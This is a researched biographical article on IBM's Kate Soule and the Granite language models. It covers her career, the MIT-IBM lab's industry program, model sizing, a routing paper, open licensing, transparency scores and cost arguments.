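# Kate Soule: career and role in IBM's Granite language models

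## Statistics, consulting and research strategy: the career up to 2022

Kate Soule is director of technical product management for Granite, the family of language models that IBM develops and publishes for anyone to use. The job involves deciding what the models should do, for whom and in what order, and coordinating the people who build them. Soule came to it through statistics, consulting and business school. She has no PhD, and her earliest known job at IBM was on the business side of research, at a laboratory IBM ran jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

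A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behavior comes from numbers tuned on examples, not from hand-written rules) trained on huge quantities of text to predict and generate text. Soule explained the idea in *Foundation Models Driving Business Value*, a short IBM video from the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. During training, the model receives the words "no use crying over spilled" and must predict "milk", and it repeats this over terabytes of sentences. The trained model can then use the same skill for other tasks. If it is given a sentence and asked whether the sentiment is positive or negative, the natural next word is the answer. Under the older approach, a company would have trained a separate model, with its own labeled data, for each task.

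A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. On the podcast Practical AI in March 2025, Soule explained parameters with the equation of a line fitted to a scatter of points, y = mx + b. The slope m and the intercept b are both parameters, and a language model has billions of them. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time a user asks a question, and it costs more with a large model, which may need several graphics processors.

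Granite is IBM's family of language models, along with some companion models. IBM releases them with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the parameters. The Apache 2.0 license allows commercial use with few conditions. Many of the models are small. The smallest that Soule described in March 2025 had one billion parameters and could run on a laptop. When she presented the Granite 4.0 models that October, in a RedMonk video that IBM sponsored, the emphasis was again on small size and low cost.

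IBM Research, the company's research division, makes Granite and is separate from the units that sell IBM's products. According to its *People* page, it has 3,000 researchers in labs across the world. Soule told Practical AI that IBM develops its language models there, outside any one product group, because a single model can be used in many products. The Granite team has no profit-and-loss account of its own.

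### Cornell, Deloitte and MIT Sloan

IBM and MIT have published only a few lines about Soule's early career. These appear in two short biographies, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Kate Soule* page and an older one on the IBM Research site. Both describe her years before IBM in nearly the same words, so they are effectively one source, and it comes from her employer.

Soule earned a bachelor's degree in statistics at Cornell University. She then worked at Deloitte as a senior consultant in the AI and cognitive practice of its Strategy & Operations business, where she built and delivered AI systems for clients. She later earned an MBA at MIT's Sloan School of Management, where she researched ways to explain AI and machine learning results to people without technical training. Neither biography gives dates for any of this, and none have been found elsewhere. Beyond that one description, no other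 public account of her Sloan research has been found.

Asked on Practical AI how she had arrived at Granite, Soule called herself "a little bit of a odd duck" because she comes from business and has neither a research background nor a PhD. She said she had worked as a data scientist for most of her time as a consultant, before going to business school, and had joined IBM Research to get more involved in technology.

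"No research background" is a fair description of her training, but IBM Research lists her as a co-author of a later paper, from 2023, on model routing, the automatic choice of which model should handle a request. The Sloan project was also research of a kind, though its subject was how to communicate findings rather than how to produce them. That subject turned out to be close to her later work. The spilled-milk sentence and the fitted line are both attempts to explain a technical idea to someone who has never trained a model.

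### The business side of exploratory research

Soule has said only that she joined IBM "a number of years ago", before large language models became popular. The earliest dated evidence of her working there is from July 11, 2022, when the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *A path to AI impact* quoted her as the lab's membership program lead. The older, undated IBM Research biography describes a broader job, as a senior manager leading business strategy for IBM's Exploratory AI research team, including the lab at MIT. In the video made soon after ChatGPT's release, she introduced herself as a senior manager of business strategy. These may have been two successive posts or one post described in two ways.

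David Cox, a former Harvard professor, was the scientific head of that team. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report 2021–2022* lists him as IBM's director of both Exploratory AI Research and the joint lab. "Exploratory" meant that the research was not tied to a planned product. In *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, a 2026 interview from IBM Research, Cox recalled that much of the lab's early work had felt like a speculative search across many technologies, including generative AI, for the few that might succeed. Soule's team tried to find a market for experimental technology and managed the money that outside companies put into the research.

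IBM and MIT had announced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in September 2017. IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years, according to MIT CSAIL's *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*. Researchers from both institutions worked on each project, and they published and patented together. Some of the results later went into Granite, including more efficient ways to tune models and ways to reduce the computing power and memory they need, according to the lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025). On April 29, 2026, IBM announced that the partners were adding quantum computing to the lab's agenda and renaming it the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab (IBM, 2026). Cox and the MIT director, Aude Oliva, stayed in charge.

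### How the membership program worked

The program started two years after the lab. In a post of September 17, 2019, Cox and Torralba (2019), then the lab's directors for IBM and MIT, introduced the first four members: Samsung, the medical device maker Boston Scientific, the financial data provider Refinitiv, and Nexplore, the digital arm of the Spanish construction group ACS. Nexplore wanted algorithms to help with tasks such as monitoring the quality of concrete, and Refinitiv hoped to uncover surprises in financial forecasting. Members could choose projects from the lab's portfolio, comment on proposals competing for funding, and send an employee to work beside the researchers as a "scholar in residence".

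How much each company paid for membership is not public. Cox declined to give figures in Xconomy's launch-week article, *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*, but said that members' money might eventually match IBM's original $240 million. Cox also wanted few members, in "deep, deep engagements", rather than a program that lets everybody in for a small fee. Together, these remarks imply tens of millions of dollars per company over the life of the lab, if membership stayed in single digits. Cox was expressing a hope, and nothing published since shows that the program came near it.

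Membership stayed in single digits. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022) profiles seven companies: Boston Scientific, Nexplore and Samsung from the original group, plus the London Stock Exchange Group, the bank Wells Fargo, the Australian gas producer Woodside and the German chemicals company Evonik. Several supplied comments. Evonik's representative, Yves Gorat Stommel, wrote that the company had compared a range of research programs and picked this one for its researchers, broad portfolio and flexible terms. Shelly Kalms of Woodside praised the team for making an effort to understand the company's business and technology plans. A lab is unlikely to print complaints in its own annual report, so these comments are weak evidence that the program worked, but they are better evidence that members thought they were buying access to researchers who would listen to them.

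By 2021–2022, the lab had a full list of benefits for member companies. Members received a license to use selected inventions but did not own what the lab produced. They could steer projects toward their own problems, use their own data, and build prototypes with the lab's engineers. Their employees could join project teams to learn on the job, and the companies could recruit MIT students through campus programs. Projects began with workshops to define a problem and continued with regular office hours, shared code and project reviews.

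The lab held an industry showcase for its members every year. In May 2022, technical staff from the companies spent the morning reviewing their projects with research teams, while executives met Cox and Oliva. The MIT economist Neil Thompson gave the keynote, on the cost of deep learning, which is machine learning that uses large neural networks. He said it might improve a supermarket's demand forecasts by a third and reduce spoilage, yet still cost more than the improvement was worth. His group had built a model that estimates how much computing power a system will need to reduce its errors to a chosen level, so that a company can work out the price before committing.

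Soule's contribution to the article about the day was a promotional statement that working with members would "ensure our new AI technologies solve the biggest challenges faced by industry today". Thompson's talk better shows what people around her were discussing. Some months before ChatGPT, the lab's members were considering whether a model's performance justifies its computing bill. Soule raised the question herself soon afterwards in her video, which listed compute cost first among the drawbacks of large models.

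### Two projects for member companies

The 2021–2022 report describes two completed projects in some detail but names neither the companies nor Soule. The methods came from the lab's researchers, and no date is available for her arrival at IBM, so it is unclear whether she was there when the projects began. The projects show what the program did, but she should not get credit for their results.

In the first, a manufacturer wanted to automate quality inspection with cameras and software. Each product line looked different, so the standard approach would have meant training hundreds of models, one per line, each with its own large set of example images. Training would have cost more than the automation saved. The lab instead used a form of transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from one task to train it for another. Researchers took a model trained to inspect one product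 line and used the correlations between lines to adapt it to the next. The research prototype needed 70% less training data. After 16 months the company had a pilot running on site, and the lab reported that the technique was more accurate there than traditional methods and needed less data.

The 70% figure is for the prototype, though. The lab gave no matching figure for the factory floor, and it did not quantify the gain in accuracy or say how many of the hundreds of product lines the pilot covered. Readers can conclude that the idea worked on a real production line, but not whether it saved the company money.

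The second project concerned customers who leave. A member company had years of records on its customers and wanted to know what would keep them. Such records are misleading in a predictable way. Suppose 100 customers are thinking of leaving, the sales team calls all of them, and 40 leave anyway. Of 900 contented customers, whom nobody calls, 20 leave. The calls may have saved many of the 100, but they look harmful because customers who got a call left at a rate of 40% and the rest at about 2%. The rates differ because the company called the customers who were already at risk of leaving.

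The textbook remedy is an experiment in which the company calls a random selection of at-risk customers, leaves the others alone, and compares the two groups. That is slow and expensive when there are many measures to test. The lab's researchers had developed methods that search large historical datasets for causal relationships, and they applied these to the company's records. The company received a list of 175 possible marketing interventions, ranked by how much each should reduce departures. Getting to a prototype took 13 months.

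This result is less finished than the factory pilot. The ranking is a set of predictions, and the lab did not report that the company had tried any of the 175 measures or that fewer customers left. Causal conclusions from historical data also depend on assumptions that the data alone cannot fully check, chiefly that the records omit nothing important. The lab itself chose to present both cases. In its closing summary of 2017 to 2026, on the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* page, the lab counted 54 innovations that industry members had put to use, out of more than 210 research projects, but did not say how much each was used.

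Each project addressed one problem for one company and took more than a year to reach a prototype or a pilot. Meanwhile, Soule was working with researchers in the same lab who were building generative AI. By her account, the team began to see around the autumn of 2022 how large the business uses of that technology could be.

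## From research strategy to Granite product management, 2022 to early 2025

Soule traces the Granite program to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She told Practical AI that OpenAI had shown what this kind of technology could do once somebody "force fed it enough compute". She and her colleagues then set up a program to build IBM's own family of language models, which the company could offer to customers and outside developers.

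Soule did not say who approved the program, who else was on the founding team, or when her job changed. Her strategy post had involved finding a market for experimental technology. By 2023 one of those technologies clearly had a market, and someone had to decide what IBM should build for it. This could plausibly explain her move from strategy to product management, but it is an inference.

Her job titles narrow the date only a little. An older IBM Research biography calls her a senior manager for business strategy and appears alongside a NeurIPS 2023 paper, so she may have held that post until late 2023, unless IBM was slow to update the page. The earliest dated use of the director title found so far is in the Practical AI interview of March 2025. She was already presenting the models by then, as an undated IBM video shows her introducing Granite 3.1, which was released between October 2024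 and February 2025.

### Familiar designs, carefully chosen data

IBM's *Building AI for business* (2023) introduced the first two Granite models on September 7, 2023. Each had 13 billion parameters, and one was tuned to follow instructions and the other for chat. They became generally available on September 28 in watsonx.ai, the platform on which IBM sells AI tools, and IBM (2023) announced legal protections for clients the same day. The platform already had IBM's Slate family of encoder models, which can classify text but are not built to write it. The Granite models used the decoder design, which produces text one piece at a time, and were the platform's first generative models from IBM, according to IBM's *Generative AI that’s tailored for your business needs with watsonx.ai*.

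Soule said IBM had chosen the decoder design because it was already standard. Early on, the team wanted to take few risks and learn the common ways of building a model before trying new ones. It put its effort into the data instead, aiming for a model that did what other developers' models did but was trained on text IBM had gathered through a clear and ethical process.

Much of the 2023 announcement is therefore about data. IBM collected 7 terabytes of text from the internet, academic work, computer code, legal opinions and financial reports, and cut it to 2.4 terabytes by removing duplicates and poor-quality documents. This yielded one trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A separate IBM model scored every sentence for hate and profanity. IBM avoided websites known for pirated material and reviewed every dataset for legal and other risks. *Building AI for business*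 describes the goal as an auditable link from each finished model to the exact version of the data used to train it.

This care had a commercial reason. In the same announcement, IBM said it was offering some clients Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, which a client who only wanted a capable model could use. With its own models, IBM could vouch for what had gone into them, and by October 2024 it was offering an intellectual property indemnity for every Granite model on watsonx.ai. A company that offers such an indemnity promises to cover a customer's losses if someone else brings a claim, which would be unwise if it had not checked the data.

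Outsiders can only partly trace the data used to train Granite models. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which rates how open AI models are, examined a 20-billion-parameter Granite model for writing code. It found a recognized open-source license and a published description of the model, but good documentation for only some of the data sources. IBM's publicity has also been less precise than its papers. In a February 2025 press release, IBM said it had processed 85 million PDFs for a model that reads documents. *Granite Vision* (2025), the technical paper by IBM Research's Granite Vision Team, describes what appears to be the same collection as 85 million *pages*, including 20 million from Wikipedia. Most of the other pages came from 4.6 million web files.

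*Granite Vision* also describes a compromise typical of data work. The team needed millions of questions and answers about documents, so it had Mixtral, an open model from another developer, write them. Mixtral sometimes invented things, so the team tried using other models to remove the bad pairs. It found that the improvement did not justify the extra computation and left the filter out.

### Smaller models, chosen to fit the customer's machine

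Soule recalled that when the program began, "no one really knew what they were doing". Developers wanted as many parameters as possible and limited the data to hold down training costs. Two years later, the common wisdom was to use as much data and as few parameters as possible, because that makes the finished model cheap to run.

The reversal is visible in Granite's own models. IBM trained the 2023 models, which had 13 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens, or about 77 per parameter. The main model in Granite 3.0, which IBM (2024) released on October 21, 2024, had 8 billion parameters and was trained on more than 12 trillion tokens. That is about 1,500 per parameter, roughly twenty times as many. IBM trained the model in two stages, after several thousand experiments on which data to use and how to use it.

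Granite 3.0 also included a 2-billion-parameter model and two "mixture of experts" models, which divide their parameters into groups and use only some of the groups for each piece of text. One had 3 billion parameters and used about 800 million at a time, and the other had one billion and used 400 million. IBM intended both to run on ordinary processors, without the specialized chips that large models need.

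Choosing these sizes is an example of technical product management. According to Soule, the team asks which machines customers have and then looks for the best performance that will fit on them, so that nobody has to buy another graphics processor. The targets include a laptop, a single graphics processor and a box of eight. The task has to be more valuable to justify a larger machine, and a company would not use eight processors to summarize an email. The first Granite models were also sized this way. At the usual two bytes per parameter, their 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes, and IBM advertised that the models fitted on one graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory.

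Soule's working estimate was that models of 8 billion parameters or fewer could handle 80% of business uses. She called this an application of the 80/20 rule, and it is best read as a rule of thumb for deciding where to spend money. She expected the hardest tasks to bring in less business than the many easy ones, though she did not expect large models to disappear. She also pointed out that IBM's 2-billion-parameter model beat Llama 2 70B on numerous benchmarks. Llama 2 was by then an old model, so the result is good evidence of how quickly small models improved, but little evidence of how Granite compared with the large models of 2025.

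IBM's evidence on cost was also preliminary. IBM said that a small Granite model tuned on a company's own data could rival larger models on a specific task at between a third and a twenty-third of the cost. The figures came from several early customer trials, and IBM calculated them by comparing its list prices for open models with OpenAI's for GPT-4. They don't show how often a company would succeed in tuning a model that well, or what the tuning would cost.

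Research from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab helped with the same goal. Song Han and Chuang Gan worked on quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. The lab reported that in one case they cut a model's memory use to a quarter and tripled its speed with no loss of performance. One application used a Granite code model to translate programs into Java from Cobol, an old language that many banks still use.

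IBM released Granite 3.2 on February 26, 2025. Its 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models could write out intermediate steps before answering, which tends to improve answers to hard questions but takes more computing. Developers could switch this on or off, so that simple questions would not use the extra computing (IBM, 2025). Soule described the switch as experimental and said the team was still learning where it was useful. The release also included a model for reading charts and documents, and forecasting models with fewer than 10 million parameters.

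### The 2023 paper on choosing between models

Soule is the fourth of eight authors on a September 2023 paper about how a company with models of different sizes can automatically choose which one to use for each job. Another author is Neil Thompson, the MIT economist who had spoken to the lab's members in 2022 about the cost of deep learning. The paper lists its first two authors as equal contributors, and Soule's part in it is unknown.

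*Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that comparisons of language models waste information. Researchers give the models thousands of test questions but usually publish only each model's average score. The results for individual questions show what each model is good at, and using them takes almost no extra work because they already exist.

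The method trains one predictor for each model. It converts every test question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar questions are close together. For each new question, the predictor finds the five most similar old ones and bases its prediction on how many the model answered correctly. The model's score for a new task is the average of these predictions over all the task's questions. The router picks the model with the best score, so only that model has to run.

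The predictors are often wrong on unfamiliar material, so the best version of the method corrects for their errors. Let *s* be the predicted share of questions that a model will get right, and *p* the share of the predictor's guesses that are correct. The corrected score is *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*). Suppose a predictor forecasts 80 right answers out of 100, but only 60% of its guesses are correct. Then 48 of the 80 predicted successes are real, and 8 of the 20 predicted failures are actually successes, so the corrected estimate is 56 right answers. The method estimates *p* from how far the new task is from the old ones. It chooses the model with the best overall average unless the estimates give reasonable confidence that another model will do better.

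Shnitzer and colleagues tried this on 29 datasets and 18 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They treated each dataset in turn as the new task and used the other 28 to train the predictors.

| How the model was chosen | Accuracy | Average size of chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the predictions | 0.662 | 40.3 billion |
| Share of questions predicted correct | 0.676 | 44.3 billion |
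| Always Llama 2 70B | 0.688 | 70 billion |
| Corrected score, with *p* estimated | 0.694 | 49.8 billion |
| Corrected score, with *p* known exactly | 0.735 | 33.8 billion |
| Perfect choice | 0.773 | 29.1 billion |

The gain over always using Llama 2 is only about six more correct answers in a thousand. That is 7% of the improvement that perfect choice would bring, and with only 29 tasks it could be luck. Choosing models by either of the two simpler scores did worse than always using Llama 2. The abstract's claim that routing consistently improved on any single model is therefore too strong. The saving in size is more impressive, since the chosen models were 29% smaller on average with no loss of accuracy.

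The predictors were the weak point. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, but they improved when the researchers added a few labeled examples from the new task. With 2 to 40 such examples, a router restricted to models of 13 billion parameters or fewer could match Llama 2 70B. This result is the closest in the paper to the case for Granite, that several well-chosen small models can replace a big one, although someone has to supply the examples.

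Work on routing continued at the lab. Jessica Wu, a master's student working with Mikhail Yurochkin, one of the paper's authors, built a system that ranks models by expected accuracy and price, tries them one at a time, and stops when the balance between the two looks good enough. Its ranking includes price directly, unlike the 2023 scores, but a request may pass through several models before it gets an answer. The 18 models of 2023 are out of date, so the paper's exact figures are a poor guide to what a router would gain today. In March 2025 Soule still described automatic routing that users never have to think about as something the field needed to reach.

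### Open weights and the Apache license

IBM launched Granite in 2023 as a service for watsonx clients, and the open releases came eight months later. On May 8, 2024, *Open sourcing IBM's Granite code models* (Ruiz, 2024) announced a family of models for writing and repairing code. The models had 3 to 34 billion parameters and were trained on 116 programming languages. At its Think conference on May 21, IBM announced that its most advanced language and code models were now open under Apache 2.0 (IBM, 2024). Chief executive Arvind Krishna presented support for open-source AI there as a core part of company strategy, according to *Think 2024 Announcement* (Plowden, 2024).

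Soule separated the decision into two. The first was whether to publish the weights, which would let people use the models without paying IBM. Any company has to ask why it should spend heavily on something and give it away. She said IBM found this easier to answer than most because it owns Red Hat, which sells open-source software with guarantees for business customers. IBM offers Granite in a similar way. Anyone can download the models for free, while the indemnity applies to those on IBM's own platform.

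The second decision was the license. Meta had written its own for Llama, and Google had done the same for Gemma. Soule had some sympathy with this, since a model is "a big bag of numbers" rather than software or data, and it carries risks that older licenses weren't written to cover. But IBM wanted terms that people already understood. It also expected customers to build on the models, and a customer who has spent months adapting one will not want restrictions on the result.

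She also made a larger claim, that open development was "a far more responsible environment" for the technology as a whole. Many people who work on AI safety would dispute that, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can fix flaws, look for abuse and cut off abusers. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and a user can retrain that copy until it stops refusing harmful requests. Apache 2.0 adds no rules about acceptable use. Such rules would not stop a determined abuser, but they would give the developer grounds to object.

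IBM publishes separate models that check a language model's inputs and outputs, but they protect only people who choose to run them. The safeguards trained into a model's weights can be weak even before anyone tampers with them. *Granite Vision* reports that IBM's document-reading model scored 4.5 out of 10 on a test of resisting attempts to talk it out of its restrictions, compared with 9.3 for the rival Phi-3.5-vision.

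Supporters of openness reply that outsiders can examine an open model, find its faults and improve on it. Soule's example was those checking models, an idea IBM took from others who had published theirs. A company can also run an open model on its own machines and keep its data in-house. A model of 8 billion parameters adds little risk of misuse when anyone can already download much larger ones.

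This reply is convincing for Granite, because the models are small and used mainly for routine tasks such as summarizing documents and extracting names from them. It is less convincing for the technology as a whole, which is what Soule was talking about. The argument that something stronger is already available cannot apply to the strongest model in the world, and an irreversible release would matter most for that model.

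### What "leading Granite" means

Soule told Practical AI that she leads "the technical product management for Granite", which is a narrower role than leading Granite. The credits in *Granite Vision* help to show how the work is divided. They list five technical leaders (Assaf Arbelle, Leonid Karlinsky, Peter Staar, Rogerio Feris and Tal Drory), three others under product management and one under project management. Soule is in none of these groups, but is one of eight people under "IBM Research Leadership", along with David Cox and Sriram Raghavan. Those eight names are in alphabetical order, so their order does not indicate rank.

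Cox and Raghavan had broader jobs. The lab's 2023–2024 report lists Cox as vice president for AI models at IBM Research, and IBM's February 2025 press release lists Raghavan as vice president of IBM AI Research. IBM quoted Raghavan, not Soule, on the launch of Granite 3.2. The credits suggest that Soule had a senior role in directing the program while others designed and trained the model, but they cover only one model, and other Granite teams may have divided the work differently.

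Soule also shared responsibility for product decisions. IBM's podcast page *Power of granite in business* introduces Maryam Ashoori as head of product for watsonx.ai, in charge of product strategy and delivery for the platform's foundation models. NVIDIA's *Maryam Ashoori* describes the post in the same words. Granite was among those models, so the two jobs must have overlapped. The titles suggest that Soule worked on what IBM Research built and Ashoori on what IBM sold to watsonx customers, but neither page is dated or specifies how the work was divided.

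## Public role and current post at IBM, 2024 to 2026

Soule was still director of technical product management for Granite on May 2, 2026, according to her page at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, the latest source to confirm the title. An IBM Research staff list had given the same title in July 2025. Her profile on the IBM Research site still listed her as a senior manager in May 2026, but that biography is almost certainly out of date.

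No change of title or employer is known up to December 2026, though her name is missing from several of IBM's Granite announcements that year. She was not on the panel when IBM (2026) discussed Granite 4.1 on its podcast on April 30. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, from August, does not mention her, and she is not among the 12 authors whom IBM Research (2026) lists for a further Granite release on November 30. These absences are weak evidence that she had moved on, since the lab's page still listed her as director two days after the April podcast.

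According to an IBM job advertisement, her team releases Granite to outside developers, IBM's software teams and IBM Consulting. A product manager on the team helps carry out the plan for future models, tracks the progress of researchers and engineers, and manages risks. Soule also explains the models in public, and most of what is known about her views comes from that work.

### Where Soule speaks for Granite

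Most of her known appearances are on IBM's *Mixture of Experts*, a weekly podcast that began on May 3, 2024, in which a panel discusses the week's AI news. Soule joined the fourth episode, on May 24, and took part in seven of the 24 episodes from June 7 to November 15, according to the guest lists from IBM (2024). On October 25 she and two colleagues described how the team had made Granite 3.0. Other episodes covered subjects further from her job, such as Apple's AI features, a humanoid robot and rumors about OpenAI's next model. IBM adds a disclaimer that the opinions are the speakers' own. She was on none of the five episodes that IBM's *Mixture of Experts* (2026) lists between October 30 and November 27, 2026.

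Two outlets outside IBM interviewed Soule in March 2025. Maribel Lopez spoke with her on March 10, and Lopez Research's *AI with Maribel Lopez* names no sponsor for the interview. Practical AI also interviewed her and thanked the hosting company Fly.io as its partner. IBM sponsored her six-minute conversation with Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk at TechXchange, an IBM conference. RedMonk published it on October 15 as *Kate Soule on Granite 4.0 at IBM TechXchange 2025* (2025). IBM also interviewed her for its own website that autumn.

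Even the independent interviews were friendly. When Soule told Practical AI that small models could handle 80% of uses, the host agreed and did not ask where the number came from. The interviews are a good guide to IBM's case for Granite, but the interviewers did little to test it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

On the May 2024 episode, Soule discussed the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover what went into a model (such as data, human labor and computing power), the model itself (including its size and the tests its developer ran), and what happens after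 release (such as the rules for users).

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | IBM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not included |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 64 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 95 |

The researchers changed the indicators for the third edition and made several stricter, but IBM's score still rose. Most of the other returning companies scored lower. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that IBM's disclosures earned six points that no other company earned.

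IBM's lead comes partly from the effort it put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index and kept corresponding with the researchers scored considerably higher, and IBM wrote its own. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six other companies.

IBM's business also makes some questions easy for it to answer. One indicator requires companies to disclose the main sources of customer usage data in a model's training. IBM replied, in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, that it does not train Granite on watsonx customers' prompts, and it received the point. That is fair, because the public now knows the answer, but the question is harder for a company that trains on what people type into its chatbot. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places.

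Soule's opinion of the index is mostly unknown. IBM briefly summarized her part of the episode as an explanation of the index's future. She has made no known comment on the score of 95, which came a year and a half later.

The index gives credit for publishing the results of risk tests, and a developer with bad results can earn the same point as one with good results, so a high score is not evidence that a model is safe. IBM, for example, openly published the poor safety score of its document-reading model. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model trained on the answers will look better than it is.

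IBM uses its ISO 42001 certification in a similar way. In autumn 2025 Granite became the first family of open models certified under this international standard for how an organization manages AI, after an outside auditor spent months examining IBM's development process. Soule said in IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* that she hoped the certificate would let companies "feel they can still rely on open source", which is a reasonable hope. Soule and Bergmann went further in *IBM Granite 4.0*, writing that organizations could build on the models with confidence "even in high-stakes contexts". An audit of IBM's procedures cannot support that claim, because it does not measure how often a model makes mistakes in a particular hospital or bank. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* openly describes such credentials as backing up "the sales pitch".

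### Performance for a given cost

In March 2025 Soule said she had lately been "most obsessed" with how people measure models. She wanted developers to compete on what she called the efficient frontier. If a developer runs a family of models in every possible way, with small and large models and with and without intermediate reasoning, each way can be plotted on a graph by its cost and quality. The frontier is the line through the points where no other choice gives better answers for the same money.

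A leaderboard usually shows one point per model, often an expensive one. If a developer matches last year's quality at a tenth of the price, the frontier moves a long way but the top of the leaderboard does not change. Soule was tired of companies spending huge sums on computing to raise a score by 0.02. She wanted customers to be able to choose any point on the frontier, paying little for an easy task and more for a valuable one, and eventually to have routing software choose for them.

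When IBM released Granite 3.0, Soule said in *IBM unveils Granite 3.0 AI models with focus on transparency and safety* that automation makes no sense if running a model with 400 billion parameters costs more than having a person do the work. This is generally true, but it applies to fewer jobs than it seems to. An employee who earns $30 an hour costs 50 cents a minute, so a large model that answers for five cents still saves money if it saves one minute of the employee's time. The warning matters more when one job takes dozens of calls to a model, or when a company wants to automate something it would never have paid a person to do.

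Soule and IBM both still cite leaderboards. In the same March interview, she said that IBM's forecasting models, with only one to two million parameters, were first on a Salesforce leaderboard. In the Granite 4.0 announcement, IBM cites rankings for following instructions and using software tools. This doesn't contradict her complaint, which is best understood as a complaint about scores that leave out the price. Customers still need some measure of quality, and a frontier cannot exist without one.

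Granite 4.0, which Soule announced with IBM writer Dave Bergmann, is a practical example of this argument. Most language models are transformers, which compare each piece of a text with the others, so doubling the text's length quadruples the computation. Granite 4.0 uses nine layers of another design, Mamba-2, for every transformer layer. Mamba processes text in order, so doubling the length only doubles the computation, and memory use stays constant. IBM kept some transformer layers because they are better at learning from examples in the user's request.

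Soule and Bergmann reported that the new design could cut memory use by more than 70% when handling long documents and many simultaneous users. Someone who asks a single short question will save much less, since the machine still has to hold all the model's parameters in memory. They attributed most of the gain in accuracy to better data and training rather than to the design. A three-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 model with the ordinary transformer design also beat the older eight-billion-parameter model.

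In March 2025, Soule expected that models that only reasoned at length would soon disappear and that developers would offer a single model with a switch for reasoning, as Granite 3.2 did. By October, IBM had instead decided to separate the two, because it had found that a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained to reason each did better at its own job. IBM then built step-by-step reasoning into all three sizes of its Granite 4.2 language models. iMagazine covered that release on August 26, 2026, in *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2*.

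### How good is the 80% estimate?

Soule's 80% estimate, for models of up to eight billion parameters, is difficult to check because she gave no data and did not define what counts as a use. A company might have ten uses for AI, eight of them simple, and still spend most of its computing budget on the other two. A proper test would take a representative list of business tasks, set an acceptable standard for each, and count how many a small model could meet, but no such count is known.

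Some indirect evidence supports her. All the Granite 4.0 models, including those with three billion parameters, did significantly better than the eight-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 in IBM's tests. An eight-billion-parameter model could therefore probably handle a larger share of the same tasks at the end of 2025 than in March. Soule also said that 60,000 IBM consultants were using assistants and agents built on Granite, which was the default in their software. That shows the models are good enough for some daily work, although IBM was choosing its own product.

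IBM's later models are the best evidence against her. In March 2025 Soule called the models with one to eight billion parameters the workhorses of the family. In October she and Bergmann used the same word for Granite-4.0-H-Small, which has 32 billion parameters and uses nine billion at a time. IBM recommended it for customer support and for agents that use several tools, which are ordinary business tasks. Its speed is closer to that of a nine-billion-parameter model, but a computer has to store all 32 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 64 gigabytes, compared with 16 for an eight-billion-parameter model.

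Granite 4.2 came in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and the largest always uses all its parameters. IBM suggested keeping the larger models for deeper reasoning and complex programming. It also gave the two larger models an extra stage of training in software engineering, search and similar agent work.

All of this is consistent with Soule's estimate, which always left a fifth of uses to bigger models. But customers' expectations are growing along with the models. Summarizing a document was a typical use when she gave her figure, and by August 2026 IBM was advertising agents that could navigate a large codebase. Her estimate is plausible for the routine office tasks of early 2025, but there is no good reason to assume that the share stayed the same as companies began to ask for more.

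### Dividing the work among models

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, reading the result and writing a reply. Soule told RedMonk that sending every step to the biggest model available was wasteful. IBM's approach is to give the simple steps to Granite and the difficult ones to large models from companies such as Mistral and Anthropic.

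The savings could be large. For example, if a large model costs five cents a step and a small one costs a quarter of a cent, a 20-step task costs $1 with the large model alone, but 24 cents if the small model handles 16 of the steps.

Mistakes reduce the benefit because one bad step can ruin the whole task. Suppose the large model gets each step right 99% of the time, the small one 97%, and nothing catches the errors. The large model alone will finish the task correctly about 82% of the time, and the mixed team only 59%. The mixed team still costs less per correct result, about 41 cents compared with $1.22, but only if somebody can spot the failures and start again. When a mistake is expensive or hard to notice, the large model may be better value.

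Soule also acknowledged that small models demand more work from developers. Many people now write what she called "YOLO" prompts, giving a model ten pages of instructions at once and hoping it will follow them. She doubted that small models would ever do so perfectly. Developers would have to split a job into small pieces, as software engineers do, and the price of running the model does not include that skilled work.

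She also had a commercial reason to favor this arrangement. IBM does not sell a rival to the largest models, and a workflow that combines small and large ones leaves room for Granite. Still, she acknowledged in her 2025 interview with IBM that there would always be complex reasoning tasks that "need much bigger models".

### Generative computing

IBM uses the term "generative computing" for putting ordinary software around a model to get better results from it. Soule pointed out that the products of closed AI companies already include software that works behind the scenes to improve the model's answers. With Granite, she saw particular value in software that runs a small model several times instead of a large one once.

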